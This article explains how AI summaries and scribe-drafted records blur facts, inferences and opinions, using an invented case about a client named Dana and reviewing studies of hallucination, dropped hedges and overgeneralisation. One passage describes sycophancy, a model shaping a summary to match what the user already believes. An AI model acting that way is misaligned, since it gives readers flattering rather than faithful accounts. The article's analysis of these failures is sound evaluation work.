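# Fact-opinion confusion in AI-generated summaries and professional records

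## What separates a fact, an inference and an opinion in a summary

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write summaries of news articles, meetings and medical consultations. Some workplaces also use AI scribes, which record and transcribe a conversation, then draft a note or record from it. The best-known fault in these texts is invention, such as a quotation nobody gave or a drug nobody prescribed. Fact-opinion confusion is harder to spot. It occurs when the model presents a person's guess, judgement or belief, or a guess the model added, as established fact. Even when every name and date is right, the reader can mistake somebody's view for a settled matter.

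### Six sentences from one conversation

Take an invented case. Dana, a client of a support service, tells her caseworker that she missed her last two appointments. The caseworker asks why, and she answers, "I don't know, really." She adds that she has been sleeping about four hours a night, and that her sister thinks she has stopped trying. This conversation is the source, which means the text, recording or set of documents that a summary has to represent. A model could turn it into any of these sentences:

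- "Dana said that she missed her last two appointments and sleeps about four hours a night."
- "Dana said that her sister thinks she has stopped trying."
- "Dana has stopped trying."
- "Dana missed the appointments because she was exhausted."
- "Dana was evasive about the missed appointments."
- "Dana has started taking sleeping tablets."

The sentence about appointments and sleep is a faithful report because it gives what Dana told the caseworker and identifies her as the speaker. The sentence about her sister is an attributed opinion. Attribution means the words that identify whose claim a statement is. This sentence needs both "Dana said" and "her sister thinks", because the caseworker never heard from the sister. Without them, the opinion "Dana has stopped trying" reads as a fact, and readers can't tell from the sentence that the attribution was removed.

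"Because she was exhausted" is an inference, a statement that someone concluded from the source but that the source does not contain. Dana mentioned missed appointments and poor sleep, but the writer added the "because". It is a sensible guess, and researchers who measure such guesses separately call them circumstantial inferences.

"Evasive" is a characterisation, a description that carries a judgement about a person or event. Dana gave no reason, and calling her "evasive" implies that she had one and withheld it. An evaluation is a judgement of value or importance, such as "worrying" or "flawed", and it need not describe anything in particular. The mention of sleeping tablets is a fabrication because nothing in the conversation supports it.

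### Three separate checks

A reader can check whether each sentence is true, whether the source supports it, and whether its wording makes clear that it is an observation, a report of someone's words, an inference or a judgement. Filling in the truth column requires facts from outside the conversation, so we assume that exhaustion did make Dana sleep through her alarm on both mornings and that she takes no tablets.

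| Sentence | True? | Supported by the source? | Worded as what it is? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana said that she missed two appointments and sleeps four hours | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dana said that her sister thinks she has stopped trying | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dana has stopped trying | Open to dispute | **Fails**: only the sister's view is there | **Fails**: opinion worded as fact |
| She missed them because she was exhausted | Yes | **Fails**: Dana gave no reason | **Fails**: inference worded as fact |
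| She was evasive | Open to dispute | **Fails**: the source shows only that she gave no reason | **Fails**: judgement worded as observation |
| She has started taking tablets | **Fails** | **Fails** | **Fails**: invention worded as fact |

The sentence about exhaustion is true but unfaithful, because the conversation didn't establish why Dana stayed at home. The explanation was correct by luck, although a caseworker who later hears about the alarm clock will conclude that the summary was right. If a cancelled bus had kept Dana at home, the conversation could have been identical, and the model would have had just as much reason to write "because she was exhausted".

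The checks can also give different results in other ways. If Dana actually sleeps six hours, "Dana said that she sleeps about four hours a night" is still an accurate report of a mistaken claim. Without "said that she", the sentence still matches the content of the conversation, so someone comparing it with a transcript might well pass it. But it now reads as though the caseworker had established how long Dana sleeps.

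A hedge is a word or phrase that limits how certain or general a claim is, such as "may" or "in this sample". Attribution identifies who made the claim, and a hedge can't replace it. "Dana may have stopped trying" is more cautious than "Dana has stopped trying", but both omit that the claim came from Dana's sister. "The writer's guess is that exhaustion explains the missed appointments" is clearly labelled as a guess, though the source still doesn't establish it. Whether such a guess belongs in the document depends on what the document is for.

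### Entailment, faithfulness and hallucination

Researchers who study summaries describe the check against the source in terms of entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is true. "Dana missed her last two appointments" entails "Dana missed an appointment", but it entails nothing about why she missed it. The source should entail the summary, but the reverse will rarely hold, because a summary leaves things out. Programs that test for entailment usually sort pairs of texts into entailed, contradicted and neutral, where neutral means that the first text neither entails nor contradicts the second. The sentences about exhaustion and tablets are both neutral, so an entailment test gives a reasonable guess and a pure invention the same label.

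A summary is faithful if it contains only what its source supports, even if the source is wrong, and factual if its content is true.

Much of this vocabulary goes back to *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020). The researchers collected five one-sentence summaries of each of 500 BBC news articles. Four came from neural systems of the day, and the fifth, used as the reference, was the journalist's own opening sentence. Three trained annotators marked every stretch of words that the article did not support. The researchers called these stretches hallucinations and classified them by where the material came from.

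An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the source. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and named Sadiq Khan as his likely rival, but a system described Khan as a "former London mayor". An extrinsic hallucination adds material that the source does not contain, as when another system gave Goldsmith the first name Nigel.

Between 73% and 79% of the systems' summaries contained at least one hallucination on which all three annotators agreed. Those systems were rather poor and are long obsolete, but the result for the journalists is still relevant. Unsupported material also appeared in 77% of their sentences, because a BBC journalist writes an opening line partly from knowledge that the rest of the article doesn't repeat. On faithfulness alone, the journalists did no better than the systems, but the kinds of error differed.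 Intrinsic hallucinations appeared in 7% of the journalists' sentences and 17% to 20% of the systems', and over 90% of the systems' extrinsic hallucinations were false. The researchers presumed that the journalists' sentences were factual and did not check whether they were true.

The Goldsmith article also never gave the year of the election, but the journalist and one of the systems both correctly wrote "2016" in their summaries. Maynez and colleagues call this a factual hallucination, meaning that it is true but unfaithful to the source. They argue that a good summary can draw on background knowledge, as a sports report draws on an understanding of the game, so an addition is acceptable if it is factual and improves the summary. They also note that researchers have reached no consensus on this. The argument works for elections because anybody can look up the year, but it works poorly for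 Dana, because no reference book explains why she missed two appointments and a model has only learned why other people miss theirs.

The intrinsic-extrinsic division does little to help with opinions either. "Dana has stopped trying" uses only material from the conversation, so it is presumably intrinsic. "Evasive" adds a judgement, so it is presumably extrinsic. The exhaustion sentence joins two facts from the source with a "because" that the source does not contain, and an annotator could choose either label. A reader could not tell from either label that an opinion or a guess had been presented as a fact.

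### Where usage differs

Authors disagree most about inferences. For Maynez and colleagues, a statement is not a hallucination if a reader can infer it from the document. The exhaustion sentence is therefore a hallucination if "can infer" means "is entailed", but not if it covers reasonable guesses. In practice, they were strict. When an article mentioned Barack Obama and the office of president without connecting the two, they treated a journalist's "President Obama" as an intrinsic hallucination, even though it was true.

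*TofuEval* (2024), a benchmark for summaries of dialogues, has separate error types for extrinsic information, opinion stated as fact, reasoning errors, wrong references, wrong tense or modality, and contradiction. *Can We Trust the Performance Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2024), which uses the benchmark's human annotations, lists a seventh type for subtle twists of meaning. This is the most useful of the schemes for fact-opinion confusion, but it has gaps. A reasoning error requires a wrong inference, so a correct guess that the source never states does not clearly fit any type. A sentence counts as opinion stated as fact only if it lacks words such as "might" or "probably". Read literally, that definition excludes "Dana has probably stopped trying", even though the sentence no longer attributes the opinion to the sister.

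At the other extreme, *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses a single "out-of-article" class for unverifiable facts, subjective opinions and biases that lack support in the source. "Evasive" and the sleeping tablets would both fall into it. The annotators also found it hard to agree on faithfulness. Three people judged each sentence, helped by language models that supplied arguments for and against and pointed to the relevant passages. Agreement was 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.79 for the simpler job of deciding whether a summary covered a given key fact. Min and colleagues call both figures very high, which seems generous for faithfulness, especially as agreement on medical literature was only 0.46.

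Some definitions of hallucination are based on falsehood or invention instead of support. In the single-author review *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Cossio (2025) first defines hallucination as "plausible yet nonfactual content". That definition excludes the exhaustion sentence, because the sentence is true. Cossio later counts unsupported causal claims in summaries as hallucinations, which would include it. Cossio also ties extrinsic hallucination to inconsistency with a model's training data, which Maynez and colleagues did not do, and acknowledges that inconsistent definitions make results harder to compare.

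A hallucination rate means little unless we know how hallucination was defined. The six sentences about Dana contain one hallucination if only inventions count, but four if everything without support counts. The broad definition is safer for records. Under it, a hallucination is any content in a summary that the source does not support, and a fabrication is the narrower case of an event, quotation or detail for which the source gives no basis.

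Sycophancy is a tendency, not a type of sentence. A sycophantic model fits its output to what the user believes or wants to hear. If Dana's caseworker had already written that Dana was unmotivated, a sycophantic model would be more likely to produce "Dana has stopped trying".

### Why the line itself is in dispute

The check on wording assumes that a writer can tell a judgement from an observation. This is fairly easy with "evasive" but harder with "cruel" and "neglectful". Calling a parent neglectful means reporting that a child went without food or care, and also blaming the parent for it. Philosophers call such words thick terms and disagree about whether the description can be separated from the judgement. Some think "cruel" is a plain description with disapproval added, so a careful writer can always give the description alone. Others think no neutral description covers exactly the acts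 that people call cruel, and that a person has to understand the disapproval to know which acts count. If they are right, some judgement may remain however the text is reworded.

That dispute matters less for a summary than it seems to. A second person can check the statement "The children had no cooked meal between Friday and Monday." The word "neglectful" may be fair, but a reader needs to know who used it and what that person had seen.

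Expert judgement is also hard to classify as fact or opinion. When a radiologist calls a faint mark on a scan a fracture, the claim looks factual rather than a matter of taste, because a colleague can disagree and a later scan can prove her wrong. Yet it rests on her trained judgement, not on something everyone in the room can see. The sentence "Dana is depressed" could come from a psychiatrist who assessed her, from her sister, or from a language model that processed a transcript containing "four hours a night". The wording is the same in each case, but the basis for the claim differs greatly. Professionals in medicine, social care and policing have duties to separate fact from opinion, which are easier to meet when records use more than two categories and name the source of each judgement.

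### How well people sort fact from opinion

People also find it hard to tell factual statements from opinions. The usual comparison is Pew Research Center's *Distinguishing Between Factual and Opinion Statements in the News*, a survey of 5,035 US adults in February and March 2018. Pew defines a factual statement as one that objective evidence could prove or disprove, so it can be false, and an opinion statement as one that reflects the beliefs and values of whoever expressed it. Respondents sorted five factual statements, all accurate, and five opinions, such as "Democracy is the greatest form of government".

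In Pew Research Center's survey, only 26% of people classified all five factual statements correctly, and 35% classified all five opinions correctly. For at least three out of five, the figures were 72% for factual statements and 78% for opinions. Pew described that majority result as only a little better than random guessing, which somewhat understates how well people did, because guessing would get three or more right half the time but all five only about 3% of the time. Many people can clearly do the task, but 28% got two or fewer of the factual statements right, and 22% got two or fewer of the opinions right.

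Answers varied by party, with 37% of Democrats and 17% of Republicans calling the claim that a $15 minimum wage is "essential for the health of the U.S. economy" factual. People who called a statement factual, rightly or wrongly, overwhelmingly believed it was accurate. This matters for summaries if leaving out the speaker leads readers to mistake an opinion for a fact, though the survey cannot show whether calling a statement factual makes people believe it, or the reverse.

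Pew also tested a weak form of attribution. For a separate set of statements, most respondents saw the name of a news outlet attached, and this made no difference to how Republicans or Democrats sorted the opinions. An outlet's name identifies only the publisher, whereas "her sister thinks" identifies the person whose opinion it is. Respondents also saw single sentences with no source to compare them with, so the survey tested whether they could classify a statement by its wording, but not whether they could check that a source supported it.

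Two further statements were deliberately borderline. One was "Voter fraud across the U.S. has undermined the results of our elections". Evidence bears on this claim, but nobody has defined when results count as "undermined". The other was a prediction about the effect of extra scrutiny of Muslim Americans on terrorism. Pew Research Center found that 52% of respondents called both statements opinions and 11% called both factual.

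Mettler and Mondak (2024), in *Fact-opinion differentiation*, repeated Pew's ten main items and added two in a YouGov survey of 2,500 people from March 2019. Average accuracy on the shared items was 64.6%, compared with 69.3% in Pew's data. Across all twelve items, 45.7% of respondents got six or fewer right, which is no better than chance. The worst result came from an added item, "The Earth is between 5,000 and 10,000 years old", which is false but still a statement of fact. Only 26% classed it as one. Mettler and Mondak suspect many respondents reasoned that people who believe this are wrong but entitled to their opinion.

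In 2018 a commentator named Firey rejected the exercise altogether. One of his targets was a supposedly factual item, that ISIS "lost a significant portion of its territory" in 2017. He pointed out that "significant" is subjective. Mettler and Mondak answer that Firey confuses statements of fact with facts, which is a fair reply to his general complaint, but they concede that in retrospect they would class this item as borderline. They still scored it as factual because ISIS had lost 95% of its territory by the end of that year. That reason is odd, because the size of the loss affects whether the claim is true, not whether "significant" is a judgement. In their defence, no sensible threshold for "significant" would exclude 95%. Perhaps evidence can settle whether some evaluative words apply in extreme cases but not in ordinary ones.

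Respondents may also have answered insincerely. In *Less Partisan but No More Competent*, Graham and Yair (2025) report four survey experiments with 10,614 respondents in the United States and Israel. Some respondents could rate a statement's accuracy, or their agreement with it, before classifying it as fact or opinion, so they did not need to use the classification to make a political point. From the change in answers, Graham and Yair estimate that insincere responses inflate the gap between political camps by about 50% to 60% in the United States and about 30% in Israel. Respondents did not classify statements more accurately overall, because those who had withheld a right answer they knew were roughly offset by those who had given the right answer only because it suited their side.

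## Inferences written as if the source had stated them

Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024) coined the term "circumstantial inference" in *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* for plausible conclusions drawn from indirect evidence but written as if the source had stated them, such as "because she was exhausted" in Dana's case. The term is easy to confuse with "circumstantial error", which Vakharia, Joshi and colleagues (2023) use in *Don't Believe Everything You Read* to mean a wrong date, time or place.

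### How a gap becomes a statement

In the main example, Greg messages Betsy, calling her "honey", to say that he has to stay late at work. She asks, "What about Johnny?" He asks her to pick Johnny up, but she says she can't because she is working long hours too and Tuesdays are Greg's days at the kindergarten. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, wrote in its summary that "their son Johnny has to be picked up from kindergarten", although neither Greg nor Betsy had said that Johnny was their son.

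Greg and Betsy created the gap, and Ferracane and colleagues explain why using the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, which holds that cooperative speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. If Johnny is their son, they both know it, so it would be odd for Betsy to write "What about our son Johnny?" People who know each other well therefore leave out facts that a stranger would need.

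The model then fills in the missing information with what is usual. Developers train language models to predict text, and in most text two adults who use pet names and divide up the kindergarten runs are a couple with a child. But the messages would be identical if Johnny were Betsy's son from an earlier marriage or a nephew who lives with them. Ferracane and colleagues studied only what the models wrote, so they did not observe this step, though it likely explains the output.

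Finally, the wording makes the guess easy to miss. GPT-4's sentence is about who will collect Johnny and mentions "their son" only in passing, so a reader who checks it will probably check the pick-up rather than the relationship. "Johnny, who may be their son" would make the uncertainty clear, but it is longer, and summaries are supposed to be short.

Grice's maxim explains why the gap exists, but a guess that fills it can still be wrong. Betsy already knows who Johnny is, while the model has to infer it from the words alone. In another dialogue, Peyton complains about waiting for a video game and Cameron replies, "Honey, I am not having enough time to come home." A model summarised this as Cameron being unable to bring the game "for their daughter Peyton". Here "honey" served as evidence of a parent and child, whereas in Greg's message it helped to suggest a couple.

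### What Ferracane and colleagues measured

The study compared GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B, a much smaller model from Stanford, with older systems trained specifically to summarise, such as BART. The conversations came from SAMSum, a collection of messenger chats that linguists made up, and DialogSum, a collection of everyday spoken dialogues. GPT-4 and Alpaca received a one-line request for a summary, with no examples.

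Two linguists hired as fact-checkers marked every part of a summary that distorted the dialogue or had no support in it. Their markings overlapped with a pairwise F1 score of 66.94%, where 100% would mean identical markings. One of the researchers, also a linguist, then sorted the marked parts by type of error.

About 23% of GPT-4's summaries contained at least one inconsistency. That was better than the older systems, but Ferracane and colleagues contrast it with an earlier finding of under 5% for GPT-3 on news articles. The mix of errors had also changed:

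| Type of error | GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B | BART |
|---|---|---|
| Circumstantial inferences, as a share of all errors | About 38% | 1% |
| Logical errors, as a share of all errors | About 17% | Over 50% |
| Misattributions, as a share of referential errors | 58% | 5% |

Logical errors include events in the wrong order and misplaced negatives. A referential error connects a pronoun, statement or action to the wrong person. Misattribution is a type of referential error that credits one speaker with another's words or actions. In one dialogue, the second speaker says, "Please call me or send e-mail", but the summary attributes the offer to the first speaker. Nearly all of BART's referential errors were mixed-up pronouns and names. A misattribution is harder to notice because the sentence names a speaker and so looks properly sourced.

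The 38% is a share of errors, not of summaries, and more than three quarters of GPT-4's summaries had nothing marked. It also depends on how one person sorted the errors. The fact-checkers had instructions to ignore additions that were common knowledge or logical inferences, but to mark those that relied on outside facts or deductions. "Their son" is a deduction that a less strict reader could accept as obvious, so the count may well be too low. Still, neither problem is likely to explain the gap between 38% and 1%. The language models drew fewer illogical conclusions than BART and more sensible ones that nobody had stated, and both differences probably come from the same improvement in ability.

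Two of the three researchers, Ferracane and Lipton, worked at Abridge, which sells AI scribes. They had a commercial interest in the subject, although the result does not make automatic summaries look good.

They also tested whether software could catch the errors, using balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on consistent and inconsistent summaries so that guessing scores 50%. Four older tools, which compare answers to questions or test for entailment, scored between 40% and 50% on the language models' summaries. ChatGPT reached 60% when asked whether a summary was consistent, compared with 73% on summaries from the older systems. The best method gave ChatGPT a separate prompt for each type of error, then asked it to rate how well the dialogue supported each suspect phrase. This method reached 70% with a few worked examples, but it found only about 31% of the exact words the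 linguists had marked, and most of the words it flagged were ones they had not marked.

### Whether newer models still do it

GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B are both several generations old. In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 28 later models on 1,800 conversations from six settings, including meetings, medical consultations and customer service. A separate model split each summary into single claims and judged whether the conversation supported each one. Its balanced accuracy against human judges was 87%.

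Everyday chat, again taken from SAMSum and DialogSum, produced the least faithful summaries for nearly every model. The conversations supported 93.1% of the claims in GPT-5's chat summaries, compared with 98.2% for meetings, even though the meetings were nearly fifty times as long. The older GPT-4o did slightly better on chat, at 93.9%. Models that reason at length before answering were no more faithful. Across all settings, the large Qwen3 model scored 95.3% without reasoning and 93.9% with it.

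The maxim of quantity would predict this, since friends leave more unsaid than councillors or executives who speak for the record. But Zhou and colleagues did not sort the unsupported claims by type, so a wrong name and a sensible guess count the same. Their figures also can't be compared with the earlier 23%, which is a share of summaries, not claims.

*DIAL-SUMMER*, a 2026 framework for dialogue summaries, has an error category that includes turning a question in the dialogue into a statement in the summary. If the caseworker asked "Were you exhausted?" and Dana shrugged, writing "Dana was exhausted" would be this kind of error. The category also covers exaggeration and misread idioms, so its overall rate would not show how often summaries present inferences as statements from the source.

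Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, came closer to counting inferred content, though in summaries of documents. They label a summary sentence "out-dependent" if the document alone does not entail it, but the document and outside knowledge together do. They label it "fabricated" if even the two together do not entail it and it does not contradict the document. For example, one article described the golfer Jack Nicklaus wearing the green jacket, and a summary credited him with winning the Masters Tournament. That sentence is out-dependent because a reader has to know that the Masters winner receives a green jacket. Annotators had to support each out-dependent label with a link to a reliable web page.

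About 6% of GPT-5's sentences were unfaithful. Another 16% were in a "not sure" group, which across all models consisted almost entirely of "out-dependent" sentences, meaning those with content that needed outside knowledge. So GPT-5 added such content more often than it made plain errors.

"Their son" fits this scheme badly. No web page records who Johnny's parents are, and how families usually live doesn't settle whether he is their son, so the phrase is a fabrication under Ding and colleagues' definitions, like Dana's sleeping tablets. The 16% therefore measures additions that a reader could look up, and a guess about a private person would count among the 6%.

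These results suggest that models from 2025 still add content that the source does not state, and that they are still least faithful with everyday conversation. Neither set of figures separates out circumstantial inference, so we don't know how much of the added content it accounts for. The newest model that Zhou and colleagues tested dates from November 2025.

### Which additions people accept

Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, tried to separate additions that readers would welcome from those they would not. Ten models each summarised 66 passages, and annotators gave any suspect wording one of three labels:

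- **Unwanted:** the wording contradicts the passage, or adds something that is neither supported by it, inferable from it nor factual.
- **Benign:** the wording is clearly a hallucination, but world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it, so a reader finds it acceptable or even welcome.
- **Questionable:** people may disagree about whether it is a hallucination at all.

For example, a passage reports that 23% of students at the University of Mississippi belong to minorities and that its international students come from 90 nations. Summarizing this as "The University of Mississippi has a diverse student body" is a benign inference. Describing a train that was 2 hours 45 minutes late as "almost 3 hours" late is questionable.

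Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination, first worked alone and then discussed their differences. Agreement in the first round was sometimes as low as 0, which is no better than chance. After discussion, it was 0.75 on the choice between "consistent" and "unwanted". It fell to 0.68 when "benign" cases were grouped with "consistent" ones, and to 0.58 when "questionable" cases formed a third group. The annotators mostly agreed on plain errors but agreed much less on borderline cases.

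In one published example, a passage from February 2020 reports 77,984 confirmed cases across every province of China, and a summary calls them cases "of the disease". Annotators labelled this inference "unwanted" because the passage doesn't specify a disease. Another passage names the directors and writers of *Finding Dory*, and the annotators labelled a summary that calls it a film "benign". The inference about the disease is surely at least as safe. "I ate a lot for lunch", summarised as "Overeating causes obesity", also counts as benign, though that claim doesn't belong in a summary of the sentence. "Diverse" is a judgement about the figures, and another reader could disagree with it given the same 23%.

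Ding and colleagues call these definitions subjective, and they relabelled several cases. In one, the passage mentioned "another explosion" at a chemical plant in July 2013, and the summary called it the last one. Two of three annotators had chosen "questionable", but Ding and colleagues classed it as out-dependent because outside knowledge can show whether a later explosion occurred. Their test is clearer, though it can't settle a case like Johnny's.

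Treating benign additions more strictly also changes how the models rank. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had unwanted content in 49% of its summaries, which put it fourth of the ten models. When benign and questionable content counted too, its rate rose to 84% and it dropped to joint seventh. These rates are high partly because Bao and colleagues chose passages on which automatic detectors disagreed, so the rates don't apply to ordinary summaries. Many of the researchers worked at Vectara, which makes some of the detectors they tested. None of the detectors, including Vectara's, had a balanced accuracy above 58%.

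Human-labelled examples helped a model find unwanted content in summaries but not recognise benign content. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) gave the model, for each summary it judged, nine other summaries of the same article with their human labels. Of 84 benign summaries, the model labelled 51 consistent, 23 unwanted and only 10 benign.

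### When an inference belongs in a summary

One argument for allowing inferences is that they make a summary readable. Bao and colleagues argue that users often value what a model adds through reasoning and knowledge, and Ferracane and colleagues consider such inferences reasonable in casual conversation, especially when the dialogue is ambiguous. People also make inferences when they write summaries. In a SAMSum chat reproduced by Vakharia and colleagues, Chuck hopes to order a restaurant's seafood tagliatelle because he has been "dreaming about it" for a month. The summary states that the tagliatelle there "are very good". Vakharia and colleagues still describe SAMSum's summaries as free of hallucination, because linguists wrote them.

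The guesses may usually be right, as defenders can argue, but none of these studies measured how often they are. Nobody could measure it with SAMSum, because linguists invented the chats and there is no fact about who Johnny's parents are. Guesses based on what is usual will also tend to be wrong for people whose lives are unusual, such as a child in the care of relatives, and high average accuracy would hide those errors.

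Ferracane and colleagues say that context matters, because inferring diabetes from a patient's talk about blood sugar is more consequential than inferring a family tie. They are right about that example, but the stakes depend on what somebody will do because of the sentence, not on its topic alone. Calling Johnny "their son" is harmless in a digest of Greg's messages but could be serious in a kindergarten's record of who may collect him.

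It also matters whether anyone can correct the mistake. Betsy would spot a wrong family tie at once, but a patient may never see a wrong diagnosis in her notes. Once a second doctor has copied it into a referral letter, it looks as if two doctors believe it.

The writer of a summary often can't predict either of these things, because the summary may be passed on well beyond its first reader. It is then especially important that readers can tell which statements are inferences. If a summary says "The patient discussed her blood sugar readings; no diagnosis was mentioned", the next doctor can ask whether there is one. A label is not always enough, since a busy reader may act on "possible diabetes" anyway, and labelling every small inference would make a summary tiresome to read. Often the writer can leave the guess out, as Greg and Betsy lose nothing if the summary just calls him Johnny.

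## Opinions and uncertain claims restated as facts

A model can also present a claim as fact without adding a guess of its own, just by leaving out who made the claim, how sure that person was, or which cases it covered.

### How a shorter sentence can claim more

Removing an attribution, hedge or limit of scope from a sentence makes it claim more, so the shorter sentence needs more evidence than the original. A person who said something may have been mistaken or lying, something described as possible may be false, and a finding from one sample may not hold in general because the sample may be unusual. Most other cuts make a sentence claim less. For example, a summary that drops the month from "Dana missed two appointments in March" loses a detail but stays faithful.

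Verbs such as "knows" are an exception. "Dana knows that the office has moved" entails that the office has moved, because nobody can know something that isn't true. "Said", "believes" and "submits" don't entail the claim that follows them. In a court judgment, the judge usually sets out each side's arguments before deciding, so "The tenant submits that the notice was invalid" can appear in a judgment that upholds the notice. A summary that omitted "the tenant submits that" would present the losing argument as the court's decision.

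### One sentence, shortened in stages

Suppose that Priya, who manages the service that supports Dana, has tried out text reminders on a few clients. Her claim loses one part at a time:

| Sentence | What has gone | What a reader now believes |
|---|---|---|
| Priya said that text reminders may have reduced missed appointments among the 40 clients who received them. | Nothing | Priya sees a possible effect in one small group |
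| Priya said that text reminders may have reduced missed appointments. | The 40 clients | Priya sees a possible effect across the service |
| Priya said that text reminders reduced missed appointments. | "may have" | Priya is sure that they worked |
| Text reminders reduced missed appointments. | "Priya said that" | They worked, and somebody has established it |
| Text reminders reduce missed appointments. | The past tense | They work in general |

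"Priya said that text reminders reduced missed appointments" still names her, but she never said it.

The last change removes one letter and produces a generic, a statement about a whole category without a word such as "some" or "most". "Statins reduce cardiovascular events" is also a generic, and it could mean that statins help some, most or all patients. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) reports that laypeople, scientists and language models interpret such sentences differently.

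A summary can save space without restating an uncertain claim as fact. "Priya said reminders may have helped in one group of 40" has eleven words, compared with seventeen in the original and five in the final version.

### Why these words are at risk

A summariser may drop "reportedly" because it looks like phrasing rather than content. *Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026) makes this argument about AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks and store short notes for later use. Developers tune the agents' memory systems for size, speed and successful retrieval, all of which favour dropping words that don't carry the answer. English makes such words easy to drop because the sentence is still complete without them. In many other languages, speakers making a statement must mark whether they saw the event, inferred it or heard about it.

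Kwon wrote 60 claims in two forms. One put the doubt or source in a bracketed remark, such as "(unconfirmed)", and the other put it in a labelled field, such as "CERTAINTY: rumor". A model then compressed each claim along with unrelated notes, and a separate reader, also a model, judged what was left. When Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, had to fit eight notes into 25 words, the results were:

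| Form of the original note | Kept as uncertain or attributed | Stored as bare fact | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracketed remark | 21% | 28% | 52% |
| Labelled field | 44% | 11% | 45% |

Among the claims that were kept, more than half of those qualified in brackets were restated as facts. Making the bracketed remarks longer did not help, so they were not dropped merely because they were short.

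The test required much shorter summaries than ordinary summarising does, allowing 25 words for eight notes, or about three words each. The notes were also invented, and Haiku judged its own output. Kwon, who works alone, lists nine claims withdrawn from earlier drafts. A first version with only ten claims showed no clear difference between the two forms. On the 60 claims, however, the larger Sonnet 4.5 showed a similar gap, keeping the doubt or source in 56.1% of labelled notes and 40.8% of bracketed ones.

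Losses also depend on how the source expresses doubt. Kwon (2026), in *FACTWASH*, calls the removal of speaker, certainty and date "factwashing". It affected 55% of the stored notes that came from conversational hearsay but only 7% of those from business email. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), summaries of Japanese YouTube transcripts lost many conversational hedges. Formal hedges became more common, but not enough to make up for the loss. Both results suggest that spoken uncertainty is especially likely to disappear, which is a concern for records drafted from conversations.

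### When "possible" becomes definite

Doctors use hedges to tell each other what to do next. "Possible pneumonia" may call for another scan, while "pneumonia" may call for treatment. *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) examined what happens to such phrases in 1,200 extracts from hospital notes, radiology reports and pathology reports. A program that didn't use a language model found 9,184 cases where a phrase indicated how certain a medical condition was, then sorted the phrases into five levels, including "probable", "possible" and "indeterminate".

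Three models (gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) wrote handover summaries for clinicians and plain-language versions for patients. They worked either from a basic request or from one that also told them to keep uncertain statements uncertain. Only about half of the conditions appeared in the basic summaries at all. The percentages below cover the conditions that did appear, with the range across the three models:

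| Task | Request | Same level of certainty | Became definite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary for clinicians | Basic | 43–46% | 38–42% |
| Summary for clinicians | Keep uncertainty | 56–63% | 24–29% |
| Version for patients | Basic | 34–39% | 43–45% |
| Version for patients | Keep uncertainty | 43–48% | 34–40% |

The models made a statement less certain in only about 2% of cases, whereas careless rewriting should produce errors in both directions. The patient versions were worse than the summaries, although patients are the readers least able to check the evidence.

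About 35% of the pairs are plain negatives, such as "no evidence of pneumonia", where the doctor isn't expressing doubt. The overall rates combine the loss of "no evidence of" with the loss of "possible", although these are different mistakes and the first is arguably worse. Du and colleagues also favoured documents with many levels of uncertainty, so results may be better for ordinary notes. Two reviewers with medical backgrounds checked a sample of the program's pairs and found 82% correct.

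When Du and colleagues showed Gemini one phrase at a time and asked what level of certainty it expressed, Gemini was right 78.4% of the time. It confused "probable" with "possible" fairly often but rarely mistook a plain negative. Failure to recognise hedges therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason models drop them. Du and colleagues suspect that models drop hedges they can recognise for the sake of brevity and fluency, perhaps because they learn from simplified texts, in which people often drop hedges. The improvement from a single extra instruction fits that explanation.

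### Study results without their limits

The best-known evidence on scope comes from Peters and Chin-Yee's *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Royal Society Open Science, 2025). They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full medical articles. Two coders labelled a text "generalised" if its results contained a generic claim, a finding in the present tense or a recommendation for action. A third coder checked 100 texts without knowing which came from models, and agreement was high.

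In one trial, a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A summary generated by LLaMA 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for them, but omitted the dose, the 26-week duration and the comparison with a placebo.

For 100 abstracts from leading medical journals, the share of generalised texts was:

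| Text | Basic request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 2 | 19% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | – |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Peters and Chin-Yee measure a model's overgeneralisation by subtracting the abstracts' rate of 20% from the model's rate. Their main finding, based on this measure, is that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases.

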